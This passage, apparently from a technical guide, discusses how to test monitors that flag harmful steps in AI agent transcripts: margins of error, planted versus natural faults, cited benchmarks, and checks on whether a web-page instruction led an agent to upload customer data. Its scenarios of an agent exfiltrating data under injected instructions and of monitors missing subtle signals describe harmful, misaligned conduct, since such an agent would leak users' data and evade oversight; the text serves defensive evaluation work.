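The joint score also leaves out harmless runs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are harmful, and the first monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The reviewer gets 90 correct flags and 99 false ones, and only 54 of the 189 flags (29%) lead her directly to an upload.

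### How many trials a test needs

If a monitor is right in a share $p$ of $n$ independent trials, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 60% correct in 200 trials, the margin of error is 6.8 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. Reducing the margin to three points takes about 1,000 trials.

The 200 planted runs described above aren't independent, because they are copies of only ten original runs. If one job's logs are hard to interpret, a monitor may fail on all 20 copies. A common correction divides the number of trials by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of copies per run and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on copies of the same run. With 20 copies and a correlation of 0.2, the 200 trials are equivalent to only about 42 independent ones, and the margin grows to 15 points. Using 200 different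 runs with one upload each would give a much more precise result, but testers could no longer compare different places within the same run. Fifty runs with four places each is a reasonable compromise.

Testers should also report accuracy by position, since a high average can hide low accuracy in one part of the transcript. *TimeStampEval* (2025) tests how well language models find passages in ten transcripts from the US House and Senate. In one setup, overall accuracy was 97.1% on 1,800 questions, with 99% in the first third of the transcript, 95.4% in the middle and 97.0% in the last. A test with 200 trials couldn't detect such a small dip, because at 60% accuracy the margin of error for each third would be about 12 points, even if all the trials were independent.

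### How planted signals differ from natural ones

A planted signal may be stronger than anything in a real run. Rubin and colleagues estimate that the vector behind the 88% result was about twice as long as a typical activation at that layer. Zou and colleagues used vectors three to six times as long as the activations they changed. Testers can plant signals at several strengths and report how quickly accuracy falls as the signals weaken. In a transcript, the strongest signal might be a command that names a file of customer data and an unfamiliar server, and the weakest might be a routine backup with one character changed in the address. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) introduces subtle errors by giving a tool a wrong argument in a valid format, then compares the result with a clean run of the same task.

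Planted signals also tend to be short. An inserted upload takes one step, while a real agent might take forty steps to prepare a leak. The runs that contain planted signals are often shorter too. Runs in Who&When Pro, which has introduced errors, average 7.5 steps, compared with 156 for the natural failures in LongRCA Bench. The two benchmarks define a step differently, however.

A planted signal can also stand out from its surroundings. In 468 failed runs from one domain, Xu and Gao compared a classifier that used the words of each turn with one that used only the turn's structure. The word classifier scored higher on planted errors (64.2% to 44.6%) but lower on natural ones (58.1% to 63.1%), so the wording was an extra clue only when someone had planted the error.

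The proportion of planted errors can decide which method ranks first. In Xu and Gao's main test, the most accurate method beats the runner-up only if planted errors make up more than 63.0% of the test set, and they made up 66.3%. But some of the difference between planted and natural errors comes from their subject matter, because every coding failure in that test was planted. Among the other failures, the word classifier's advantage on planted errors shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the remaining 12.5 could be due to chance.

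*CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for catching agent failures, lists several checks for planted faults. A simple detector that looks only for side effects of the planting shouldn't be able to tell planted runs from clean ones. The planted runs should resemble clean runs overall, and people who inspect a sample should agree that the marked step is a real fault.

Getting the agent to produce the event can make the wording more natural. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* does this by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at the chosen step. The testers then have to remove that instruction from the log so that the monitor can't use it to find the step.

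Filtering can make the labels more reliable but the cases less typical. According to *ReCast*, Who&When Pro keeps an introduced error only if it turns a successful run into a failed one. This filter gives good evidence that the marked step caused the failure, but it removes errors that the agent noticed and repaired. In the overnight run, it could also discard a data leak, because an agent can leak customer data and still finish its work on the software.

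*DataTrace* (2026) compares planted faults with ten real incidents in data-processing systems. The two sets had no family of faults in common. Nearly all the real incidents were logic mistakes that produced no error message, while the planted faults also included structural faults and visible symptoms. Accuracy on planted faults is a poor guide to accuracy on real ones, but the three models tested ranked in the same order on both sets, which suggests that planted faults can help a developer choose between monitors. However, three models can be ranked in only six ways, so the agreement could easily be luck.

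### Checking a location in a real run

In a real run, nobody knows the right answer in advance, but testers can change the passage that the monitor names and see what happens. Suppose the monitor reports that the web page at step 1,200 led the agent to upload the files. The testers restore the system to its state just before that step and continue the run with three versions of the log:

- the original page;
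- the same page with the suspicious instruction replaced by harmless text of similar length;
- the original page, but with a similar change to some other page the agent had read.

An agent can behave differently from run to run, so each version needs several runs. If the agent uploads the files in 16 of 20 runs with the original page, 3 of 20 with the altered page and 15 of 20 with a change elsewhere in the log, the instruction at step 1,200 probably mattered. The third version shows that the drop doesn't come simply from editing the log. Activation patching applies the same logic inside the network.

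If the uploads continue after the change, the monitor may still have named a real cause, because another page might contain the same instruction.

This check suits claims about causes. It adds nothing to the claim that the upload is at step 1,451, because removing the upload command removes the upload, and a reviewer can confirm the location by reading the step. For that claim, testing the monitor's behaviour is more useful than testing the agent's. The testers replace the command with a permitted upload, compress the run again and see whether the monitor still raises an alarm. If it does, something else in the run is enough to trigger it, possibly a second harmful action or a harmless file that the monitor misclassified as one.
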